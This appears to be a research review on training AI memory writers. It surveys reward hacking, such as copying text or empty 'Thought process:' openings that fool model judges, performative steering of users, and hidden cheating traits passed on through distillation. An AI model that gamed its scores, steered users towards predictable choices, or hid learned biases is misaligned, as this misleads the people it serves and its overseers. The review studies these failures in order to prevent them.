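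CMI-Mem gives the cleanest comparison because it changes only the writer's reward. The writer trained on the local score alone scored 11.5 points lower than the one trained on correct answers and 22 points lower than the one trained on both. The comparisons in TRUSTMEM, Mem-α and InfoMem do not isolate a writer trained only on a local score.

The loss in usefulness ranged from almost nothing to 22 points. Much of that range probably reflects how much judgement about what is worth storing the local signal already contained. CMI-Mem's score contained very little, while GPT-5's runs contained a good deal, as did DeltaMem's target memories, which improved answers by about four points. Hy-Memory's larger gains came through a frozen reader, so they show what a developer can achieve with test questions instead of finished tasks.

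In CMI-Mem, the outcome was also a correct answer to a question about past chats. An agent that edits code or searches the web makes many decisions from its memory, and an early omission can affect all of them. Results on such tasks better indicate how much usefulness is lost over long tasks, but they compare training objectives less directly.

### A reconstruction-trained writer on agent tasks

*SUMONE* takes a memory writer trained only on reconstruction and tests it with agents that do web research and fix software. When an agent's context reaches 32,000 tokens, the writer, a model with 2 billion weights, summarises the older part of the history and leaves the recent turns unchanged. The agent is a separate, much larger model that was not used in training the writer.

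The developers also trained a second writer from the same starting model, with the same data and length penalty, but had a language model judge each summary directly instead of testing it by reconstruction. DeepSearchQA consists of web research questions and SWE-bench Verified of real software problems. These are the scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Memory | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Verified | LongMemEval-S |
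|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Untrained writer | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Trained on a judge's rating | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Trained on reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| CoMem, trained on agent behaviour | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

On both agent tasks, the reconstruction-trained writer scored within 0.04 of the full history, at about a quarter of the cost. CoMem, whose training signal came from the behaviour of the agent using its memories, did worse on all three tests. But CoMem is a different system, so this comparison can't establish that its training signal was the reason.

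A loss of 0.04 is small compared with the near-total failure in the cooking games. Much of the difference is probably due to how often the memory was rewritten. The web research agent needed a summary about 1.6 times per question and the software agent 2.5 times per problem, whereas the cooking writer replaced its whole memory at every step. Agents can also often recover a lost detail by reopening a file or repeating a search. That isn't possible in LongMemEval-S, where the reconstruction-trained writer scored 0.30 below the full history. It did worst on questions about when things happened, scoring 0.36 compared with 0.80.

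The choice of local objective mattered a good deal. Training the writer on reconstruction instead of a judge's rating raised scores by 0.05 to 0.11, even though neither objective used the task's outcome. The judge-trained writer did better only on questions about facts that had changed over time, scoring 0.71 against 0.43. Reconstruction gives as much credit for an old hotel booking as for the one that replaced it.

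Developers can also train the reader on outcomes and leave the writer alone. *SUMONE*'s developers trained the agents by reinforcement learning on search and coding tasks while the finished writer supplied the summaries:

| Trained agent with | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Its own summaries | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Summaries by the reconstruction-trained writer | 0.55 | 0.68 |

With the separate writer, training the agent raised its SWE-bench score from 0.59 to 0.68, above the 0.63 that the untrained agent reached with its full history. The agent that wrote its own summaries did slightly better on one task and slightly worse on the other. The paper does not specify whether the task reward also shaped how that agent summarised. If it did, this is close to a comparison between end-to-end training and a locally trained writer, and the two roughly tie. The separate writer was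 also far smaller than the agent. These results suggest that, for tasks that need only a few summaries, training the agent that reads them can make up for much of what a local objective leaves out.

### SUMER searches the history instead of compressing it

Zheng and colleagues removed the writer's choices. Their agent, SUMER, uses a store that keeps every message of a conversation unchanged, with its speaker and date. When a question arrives, the agent searches by meaning or by keyword and reads the results along with the two messages before and after each one. It repeats this until it is ready to answer, with a limit of 20 turns.

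The agent learns by reinforcement learning from its final answers. A correct answer earns more the closer its wording is to the reference, a wrong one earns nothing, and failing to answer costs a point. Zheng and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on one LoCoMo conversation and tested it on the other nine. They used the same model to answer from several existing memory systems. These are the shares of answers that a language-model judge marked correct:

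| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A-MEM | 32.0% |
| MemMachine | 33.7% |
| Mem0 | 37.7% |
| Whole conversation in the context | 46.7% |
| SUMER before training | 48.6% |
| SUMER after training | 66.8% |

The untrained search agent scored 11 points higher than Mem0, the best of the dedicated memory systems, and training added another 18. Accuracy improved most on questions about time, from 22.2% to 62.7%. Questions that combined several parts of the conversation remained hard, with accuracy at 44.8%. The most important tool was search by meaning, without which accuracy fell to 61.4%.

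Zheng and colleagues conclude that learned search beats compression done without knowing the question in advance. None of their baselines had a writer trained for the task, so their results support a narrower conclusion. DeltaMem's writer, which was trained on target memories, scored 75.1 on LoCoMo, but with a stronger reader and a different judge, so comparing this score with theirs does not show which approach is better.

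The conversations were also short, averaging about 17,000 tokens, which fits inside the model's context window. The small model still struggled to use that much text, as its poor result with the whole conversation shows. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that compression may be more useful when histories are much longer than the window. Search also leaves more work for each question, and SUMER took about ten turns to reach an answer.

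With SUMER's design, a travel assistant would store the nut allergy in the traveller's own words, and the task reward could not affect what is stored. The reward would instead train the part of the system that chooses what to search for. LoCoMo does not test whether that part would learn to search for allergies unprompted, because the agent can see from each question what it needs to find out.

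## Steering that enters through the fidelity score

Training without the end-task reward removes one reason for a writer to steer the reader, but it still pushes the writer towards whatever its local score rewards. A poor note may score well because the checker can't detect its faults. The score may also depend on later events that the note helps to bring about, or on earlier notes by the same writer. All of these can change what the reader does, though much of the damage is error that favours no particular decision.

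### Copying and what replaced it

A faithfulness check usually measures what share of a text's sentences the source supports. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) used that share to reward language models for answering questions from retrieved passages. A checker can score a memory note the same way, although the models in that paper were not writing memory.

Copying is an easy way to raise this reward, because a sentence taken word for word from the source almost always passes. In one dataset with human labels, 12.2% of the sentences that models had written themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. Let $s_a$ and $s_c$ be the shares of self-written and copied sentences that pass, and $\rho$ the copied share of all sentences. The reward is then

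$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

With the labelled figures, raising $\rho$ from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the reward from 0.90 to 0.96, although the model's own sentences do not become more reliable.

Training exploited this and other shortcuts. These are the results, in percent except for length, for a model with 9 billion weights on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers:

| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
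|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

The plain reward produced short, mostly copied answers. The drift penalty kept copying steady, but the answers became shorter and emptier. An empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. With the copying penalty, the model declined most questions.

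A memory writer could get a perfect score from such a checker by writing "The traveller discussed some preferences for the trip". Copying does less harm in a memory than in an answer, because a copied "severe nut allergy" is what the reader needs, but the writer may store almost nothing else.

Keyword scores such as DeltaMem's could also lead a writer to fill its entries with likely keywords. To guard against reward hacking (earning a high reward in a way the designers did not want), Zhang and colleagues gave no credit for matches that came from unexpected updates. However, *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that a manual check of 200 summaries from its trained models found no excessive repetition of topic words. A length penalty may have helped prevent it.

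### Wording that wins over a model judge

When a language model acts as judge, its weaknesses affect the score. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the model ended up writing openings such as "Thought process:" with no reasoning after them. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, kept rewarding these responses even though it had a reference answer to compare them with. In *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a summariser sometimes produced repeated phrases or invented content that its teacher model scored highly.

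*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how far a judge's score can drift from quality. The researchers trained models on the scores of judges with 1.7 billion weights and had a much larger model score the results. Every trained model eventually earned very high scores from its own judge. When that judge scored without reasoning first, the larger model's scores fell very low. Judges that reasoned first produced better models at their peak, and the later decline was milder.

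### When an error pushes decisions one way

Most of these failures leave the reader with less information but don't favour a particular choice. If an empty note leads to an unsafe dinner in Lisbon, the reader has fallen back on its defaults, and the writer would have got the same score if the dinner had been safe. Farquhar and colleagues class such failures as single-step reward hacking, which their method MONA does not prevent. They argue that this kind of hacking is often easier to detect than a plan spread over several steps, provided developers keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately. A note about one conversation is probably small enough.

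A flaw in the score can still produce a consistent slant. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for writing user summaries that helped predict what those users would do. When the reward was the log-probability of the right label, the summaries concentrated on past activity and used little from other sources. Subtler information barely changed the probability, so including it added almost nothing to the reward. A recommender that relied on such summaries would probably offer people more of what they had already done, although nobody had rewarded that outcome.

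### Better credit and fresh judges

Pham and colleagues credit a sentence only if the model wrote it itself and the passages support it but the question alone does not. To distribute the reward, they compare each sentence with all the sentences in the sampled answers. Ordinary training gives every sentence the credit of the whole answer, so a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer is reinforced as much as a well-supported original one.

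Averaged over five datasets, this cut the unsupported share of the 9-billion-weight model's own sentences from 4.7% to 2.9%, according to a judge from another model family that had played no part in training. Answers grew from 97 to 109 words, and refusals fell from 4.9% to 0.2%. The method needs one extra check for each sentence the model writes itself, and the model now answers some questions that it should decline. The copying test also misses close paraphrases. A memory developer would probably drop that test, since accurate quotation is often welcome, but could adapt the emptiness test by giving no credit to a sentence that the checker accepts without seeing the conversation.

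Another option is to keep the judge from reading the summary. In *SUMONE*, the judge compares the reconstructed history with the original, checking how much the reconstruction recovered and how much it invented. Flattering words in the summary can't influence the judge directly because it never sees them, and a vague summary gives the reconstructor little information to use. However, the developers have to run a reconstructor with 9 billion weights, and then a judge, on every candidate summary during training. The writer can also still learn to fit the quirks of that reconstructor.

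Judges that played no part in training can expose gaming that the training judge rewards. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) instead combines several weak measures of factual accuracy in the training itself, and discards pairs of summaries on which the measures strongly disagree. This leaves less training data, and the discarded pairs may include the subtle cases. Adding judges also doesn't help where they all have the same weakness, and most model judges are poor at spotting omissions.

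### Predictions that change what they predict

A score that measures how well a note predicts the future can reward steering even when every judge is honest. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

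Let $\theta$ be the settings of a predictive model and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of outcomes $Z$ that follows when people act on its predictions. If $\ell$ is the prediction loss, the performative risk is

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all the models available. It can reach that position by predicting well, by making outcomes easier to predict, or by both. A model $\theta_{PS}$ is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the outcomes that $\theta_{PS}$ itself produces:

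$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Retraining on those outcomes would return the same model.

### A traveller who "prefers trains"

Suppose developers score a note by how well it predicts whether the traveller will next take a train or a plane. The neutral note "has used both" implies a 50% chance of each, and the traveller takes the train half the time. The note "prefers trains" implies a 90% chance of the train. It also leads the AI that reads it to offer trains first, and because the traveller usually accepts the first reasonable offer, they then take the train 90% of the time.

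The developers could use live results or a fixed record of choices that the traveller made before either note existed, half of them for trains. The log score below is the average natural logarithm of the note's probability for the actual choice, so values closer to zero are better.

| Measure | Neutral note | "Prefers trains" |
|---|---|---|
| Live results: correct guesses | 50% | 90% |
| Live results: log score | −0.69 | −0.33 |
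| Fixed log: correct guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed log: log score | −0.69 | −1.20 |

Training on live results favours "prefers trains" by either measure. On the fixed log, predictions from the same note are no more accurate than those from the neutral one, and the log score penalises their false confidence. "Prefers planes" would score equally well live if offering planes first led the traveller to choose them as reliably. The live score rewards making the traveller predictable in whichever way is easiest, regardless of what the traveller wants.

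Both notes are performatively stable, but only "prefers trains" is performatively optimal. Half the trips are by train when the neutral note is in use, so the best forecast is 50%, and nine in ten are by train when "prefers trains" is in use, so the best forecast is 90%. Retraining on past data would therefore keep a neutral note, but it would also keep "prefers trains" if an early mistake had put it there. "Prefers trains" would also score better on a log recorded while the reader was using it, so a log has to be free of the writer's influence as well as fixed.

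A performatively optimal forecaster may not be accurate. Perdomo and colleagues analyse a biased coin whose odds respond to the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.6 plus 0.3 times the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. The stable forecast is about 0.64, and the coin lands heads 64% of the time. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 0.75, although the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time. Exaggerating makes heads more likely, and the gain in predictability outweighs the inaccuracy.

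Accuracy checks are also a weak defence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data and still make forecasts that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. Stability does not guarantee quality either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that search for stable points settle on the model with the highest performative risk.

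### Fidelity to the past and accuracy about the future

What the traveller said in session 1 is fixed by the time the writer produces a note. The writer can raise a score for matching those words by recording them well or by fooling the checker, but not by changing them. The note can, however, influence what the traveller does in session 9. A score for accuracy about the future can therefore reward steering the traveller, which a score for fidelity to the past does not, even if the training code labels both as accuracy.

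Some memory entries are partly forecasts. "Prefers trains" suggests what a traveller will choose, whereas "said that the last train journey was pleasant" only records a remark. A checker can test whether the conversation supports "prefers trains", but if developers score that entry by whether the traveller later takes trains, they are rewarding an outcome.

*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026), a memory method from Google, rewards summaries that help a separate model predict a target. When the system reads a scientific paper, the target is the answers to questions about it, which no summary can change. In dialogue, the target can be a simulated user's intent, which may shift in response to the reader's replies, and those replies depend on the summary. The paper's theorem limits how much value the reader loses through compression, but it does not rule out a writer scoring higher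 by making the user's intent easier to predict.

Jeong and colleagues describe a different failure of predictive scores, in which the writer invents plausible text that happens to correlate with the target. To discourage this, they add a reward for consistency with the previous summary and the newest observation. This reward ties the text to information the writer received, but it doesn't remove the reader's influence on the user.

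Scoring the writer on logs it could not affect removes the incentive to steer. But these logs become outdated, and they contain only the options offered at the time. Once most users have an assistant with memory, developers may have to collect new logs by running some sessions without memory or by offering options in random order, which can worsen service for the users involved.

### Earlier notes as later evidence

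A writer that updates a memory takes its own earlier notes as input. If the checker also accepts those notes as evidence, an old error counts as faithful. TRUSTMEM's verifier allows claims that the old memory supports, and *MaxIM*'s consistency reward includes the previous summary, so both can give credit for keeping a mistake. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for false claims in the old memory that remain after rewriting.

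False entries in memory can last longer than omissions. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in an agent's memory and followed them to the end of the dialogue. By then, 80% of the distorted records remained, compared with 65% of the omissions. Distortions raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points over a control edit, and 97% of those wrong answers cited the distorted record. When the model checked its own work without being told that its answer was wrong, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of these cases.

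Repeated rewriting can also create errors that nobody planted. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 distil lessons from correct solutions to 19 grid puzzles it could already solve without memory, updating the lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only just over half of the puzzles. When it distilled all the solutions in a single update, it still solved every puzzle.

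More capable agents with full control of their own memory showed a similar pattern over 400 steps. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues restricted what each update could do or see:

| How GPT-5.4 updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote old lessons in place | 43.2% |
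| Added lessons with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons without editing any | 64.0% |
| Added lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Accuracy was 20 points higher when the model added lessons without seeing the old ones, which suggests that earlier mistakes were shaping later lessons. The model lost some information the first time it summarised anything, so no version with lessons matched the raw records.

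Much of this is decay in no particular direction, but a bad lesson can bias every later decision the same way. In a simulated web shop, one stored workflow led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying. Deleting that entry raised the agent's success rate. The memory writer's weights were fixed, so it had not been trained by reward to produce that bias.

Errors can also return through the agent's actions. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a cycle in which a stored rule shapes what an agent does, and the record of those actions is then used to write a new rule with the same fault. Deleting the first rule leaves the record and the new rule in place. Wang et al. compared agents that stored their rules with agents that wrote rules for one task and then discarded them. In household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 26.7% of the time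 when it stored its rules and 54.7% when it discarded them. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 92.7% and 96.0% of the time, respectively.

The evidence for the cycle itself is weaker. In most of six settings, rules descended from a rule linked to poor results were more likely to be linked to poor results themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. Wang and colleagues caution that harder tasks could produce the same pattern. Their design still stores the record of what the agent did under each temporary rule, so an error can return through that record.

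Errors do not usually reinforce themselves, at least in conversation. *When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) inserted false statements into 144 conversations and found that their influence generally faded as the conversation went on. Their influence lasted longest when it had entered the memory, and it sometimes persisted there after disappearing from ordinary replies. Correcting the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error.

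### Checking against the original record

The remedy is to score each new memory against the original record, as *SUMONE* does, and never against an earlier note. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes regularly comparing the working memory with a record that nobody can change, because repeated summarising can gradually alter how strong a stated preference appears.

Keeping the record uses storage and reduces privacy, and reading it takes computation. In the travel example, a checker that reads only the latest conversation reads nine sessions in total, while one that compares every new memory with everything said so far reads 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. Zhang and colleagues, whose results favour raw records, concede that such records grow without limit and that agents will eventually need some form of abstraction.

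The original record isn't always independent of the writer either. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, correcting only the user's follow-up questions removed 27.5% of the remaining error, and correcting both the questions and the memory removed 98.3%. Part of the false statement's effect came through what the user asked next. Similarly, if the note "prefers trains" leads the reader to offer trains first for six sessions, the conversations will accurately show a traveller who takes trains, and a checker with the complete record will approve the note. To notice the problem, the checker would also need to know what the reader offered, and in what order.

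## Steering that enters through weights, teachers and model selection

Task outcomes can influence a memory writer even if its fidelity score has no flaws. The writer may share weights with a reader that learns from outcomes, or imitate a teacher model that learned from them. Its developers may also train several writers on fidelity alone and keep the one with the best task results. Some slants exist before any of this, because ordinary language models already change the tone and emphasis of what they summarise.

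### One set of weights for writing and acting

Many agents use the same language model to write memories and to act, and change only the prompt. Developers can reward writing for fidelity and acting for task results, but training on either reward changes the same weights $\theta$.

Suppose the reader takes action $a$ after seeing note $m$, and the result beats the average by $A$. With step size $\eta$, training moves the weights by $\eta A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid m)$. For a small step, the log-probability of any note $m'$ about a history $h'$ then changes by about

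$$\Delta \log p_\theta(m' \mid h') \;\approx\; \eta A\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid m) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(m' \mid h')$$

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Suppose a model has two weights, the action's gradient is (1, 2) and the note's gradient is (3, 1). Their dot product is 5, so with $\eta A$ at 0.01 the note becomes about 5% more likely, even though it received no score. If the two roles have separate weights, the gradients have no nonzero entries in common and the dot product is zero.

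This spillover gives the writer no credit for the outcome, so it may not help the reader. A model rewarded for booking hotel restaurants might come to treat hotels as important and mention them more often in its notes. It might also get worse at recording allergies. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) found that training a model on its outputs can change the text it writes before them, and that using separate models reduces the effect.

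Spillover does not always reintroduce steering. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, one model handled both steps, yet nationality did not affect the decisions when each step had its own reward. However, the monitor scored every rewritten application, and its scores could counteract any change it could detect.

Developers can avoid spillover by giving the writer its own copy of the model. They can also freeze the shared model and train a separate adapter for each role, which takes fewer resources.

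### What a teacher passes on

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. If the teacher wrote the note $w_1, \dots, w_L$ about history $h$, the student's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_{\text{student}}(w_i \mid h,\ w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

This loss contains no reward, but the student minimises it by reproducing the teacher's habits at the same rates. If task rewards have trained a teacher to write "always eats at the hotel restaurant" for 30% of travellers, a student that imitates it perfectly will do the same. A causal diagram of the student's training would show no control incentive, because the task outcomes affected the teacher's training, which came earlier. Hy-Memory is one system whose writer began by imitating a larger model.

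A fidelity filter can remove the false hotel notes before the student sees them, but it can't easily remove a slant made up of accurate notes. Some traits also pass to the student through data that appears unrelated to them.

Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

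Teachers can pass on behaviors as well as tastes. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by hacking. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to hack in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating habit. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the text alone. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on the teacher's sampled numbers picked up part of this habit, but needed 50 times as much data as was used with probabilities.

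### When hidden traits transfer

Transfer is strongest when the teacher and student start from the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the two shared. They counted the students that became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any comparison student whose teacher had no such preference. The first three rows below are for Pythia, a family of small open models:

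| What the teacher and student share | Students that beat every comparison student | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Neither initial weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the model family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between model families is therefore possible but weak. Dubiński and colleagues found none with larger models. A teacher trained to count letters raised the accuracy of a student that shared its base model from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, while a student from another family stayed at about 9.5%.

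The training method also affects transfer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied low-rank adapters, whose rank limits the number of directions in which they can change each weight matrix. Transfer peaked at middle ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained. Feng and colleagues then retuned the learning rate for each rank and found that the peak had come from poor tuning, and that transfer fell steadily as rank rose. With the same 25,800 examples, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the teacher's favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained.

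Penalties that keep a student close to its original weights also strengthened transfer, as did more varied data. Full training offers only partial protection. It still transfers the trait once there is enough data, and Tang and colleagues saw transfer under full training in a small model. Developers of memory writers therefore face a trade-off, because separate adapters stop spillover from the reader, but hidden traits transfer best through small adapters.

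Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the prompt. One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with an empty prompt, close to its original 8.9%. This dependence would do little to protect a memory writer, which normally runs with the prompt it was trained on.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference did not transfer from teacher to student if adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations could not produce it. This may not explain every case, since Dubiński and colleagues' student models learned skills that generalised better than any single vector the researchers tried. The signal also tends to be concentrated in a few tokens. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), five tokens per sequence accounted for about two thirds of the measured owl preference.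 Leaving such tokens out of the loss weakens transfer, but developers can find them only if they know which trait to look for.

Memory notes are ordinary text, so a related effect called phantom transfer may be more relevant. Feng and colleagues describe teachers that have a preference, for example for the United Kingdom, and answer everyday instructions. A judge that knows the preference removes every answer that hints at it, but students trained on the remaining answers still acquire it, sometimes across model families. In later checks, people and model judges could often identify the preference from the remaining text, so careful auditing has some chance of catching it.

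Some developers now use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher's preferences as a reward. In one of its settings, the teacher gave high scores to a few pathological responses, and training made those responses common. If a teacher had learned which notes lead to bookings, its scores could reward a student for writing the same notes.

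None of these experiments trained a memory writer, and most of the traits were simple. The experiments still show that checking each training note for accuracy is not enough to keep a student model from picking up its teacher's habits. A teacher from another model family, or one that has never been trained on task outcomes, would be safer.

### Slants the starting model already has

A memory writer can slant its notes even without an outcome-trained teacher. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that summaries from several language models changed the source's sentiment in 26.42% of cases and gave extra weight to the beginning of the source in 10.12%.

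An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives the direction of these sentiment changes. For product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. For news interviews, most changes were from negative to neutral or from neutral to negative. GPT-4o-mini classified the sentiment, so some apparent changes may be classification errors.

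Such changes can affect decisions. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. The researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme changes in framing, so a typical summary probably has a much smaller effect. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

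The direction of the slant depends on the model and the material:

- **Hotel reviews:** *Soft Deception by Design* found that AI summaries made sentiment more positive, especially for poorly rated hotels and those with few reviews.
- **Fake reviews:** Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's summaries give fake reviews too much weight. The summaries pick out common themes, and fake reviews resemble one another.
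- **Political news:** In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models received balanced sets of articles. Small Qwen2.5 models leaned left, Llama-3 models leaned moderately right, and most models gave too little space to the centre.
- **Life stories:** *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found statistically significant shifts in the themes of interviews, but many were small.

Memory notes can themselves bias an assistant's answers. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that extracting memories from conversations made assistants more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with the user). A summary that also kept the assistant's side of the conversation reduced this effect and recalled facts equally well. A memory that stores a user's mistaken claim but omits the assistant's correction can accurately record what the user said and still push later answers towards the mistake.

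*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) found another slant in five recent models. In an unrelated chat, a user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The models recorded this in 78% to 100% of episodes, often as a general trait. With these notes in memory, four of the five models left critical information out of later answers 5 to 14 percentage points more often. Part of the increase came from having had any earlier chat. Compared with the same chat without the remark, only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a clear increase.

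### Telling inherited bias from learned steering

Developers can't tell from a single note whether its slant came from the starting model or from an incentive. They can find out by changing the reward and checking whether the slant changes too.

Suppose an untrained writer describes hotels favourably in 12% of notes where the source is neutral. If the figure is still about 12% after training on fidelity, the bias is inherited. If it instead rises to 40% when developers reward hotel bookings and falls to 5% when they reward apartment bookings, the slant changes with the reward, which is evidence of learned steering.

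An inherited bias can do as much damage as a learned one, but it is easier to correct because it does not adapt to the correction. A writer with an incentive to steer may find a new wording each time developers penalise the old one. The two are harder to distinguish when the starting model was trained on user ratings, since its bias may be steering that it learned to earn higher ratings.

### Selection can reveal an incentive that the loss hid

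Developers usually train many versions of a model and choose one. Choosing by results can favour steering even when no single training update does. Shen and Li, for example, chose checkpoints by task success, and Hy-Memory's training carries forward the best-scoring of several memory banks.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small tests of this. They call an incentive hidden if a learner could gain from some behaviour but its training does not lead it to learn that behaviour. In one test, a learner repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

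| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. The learner is trained only on the current round's reward, so it should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates. Cooperation is harmless here, but it stands for any behaviour that gives up reward now to make later rounds easier.

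Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. After each interval, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Many learners now failed, especially in large populations with short intervals.

The selection step uses only the reward from the last round of each interval. A steady defector scores −0.5 in that round, while a steady cooperator scores 0 because it benefits from its own previous move. Selection therefore copies the cooperator, even though every ordinary update pushes it to defect.

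In a second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, so the best guess was zero for both. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them removed all the randomness from the other in the next round. That guess raised the expected squared error by at least 0.25 at first but lowered it later. Learners in population-based training often guessed this way, but those in ordinary training did not.

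In the travel example, developers might train 64 writers on fidelity alone and run each with its own group of travellers for a year. If one writer's notes happen to make travellers easier to please, that writer will have better results, and the developers will choose it for those results even though its training never rewarded the effect.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. With $N$ learners and $N$ copies of the environment, learner $i$ works in environment $(i + t) \bmod N$ at step $t$. When a learner cooperates, the next learner in that environment benefits, so cooperating no longer improves the first learner's own score. In most cases, this brought cooperation close to its level under ordinary training. With only ten learners and selection after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

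Context swapping worked less well in a simulated news service, where articles changed readers' interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner but also made readers' interests change faster and further, which context swapping did not fix.

Learning without selection can also reveal a hidden incentive. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, with no weight on future rewards and no selection between learners. From a starting point chosen to make failure possible, 10 of 30 learners came to cooperate most of the time. Their cooperative moves tended to follow other cooperative moves, so the method credited cooperation with rewards that the previous move had earned. Context swapping prevented this in every run.

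If swapping gives the traveller a new writer after session 1, the first writer gains nothing from having made that traveller easier to please, and it also gets no credit for having recorded the allergy that matters in session 9. Swapping can therefore protect a comparison of fidelity scores over many sessions, but it doesn't suit a comparison of long-term usefulness.

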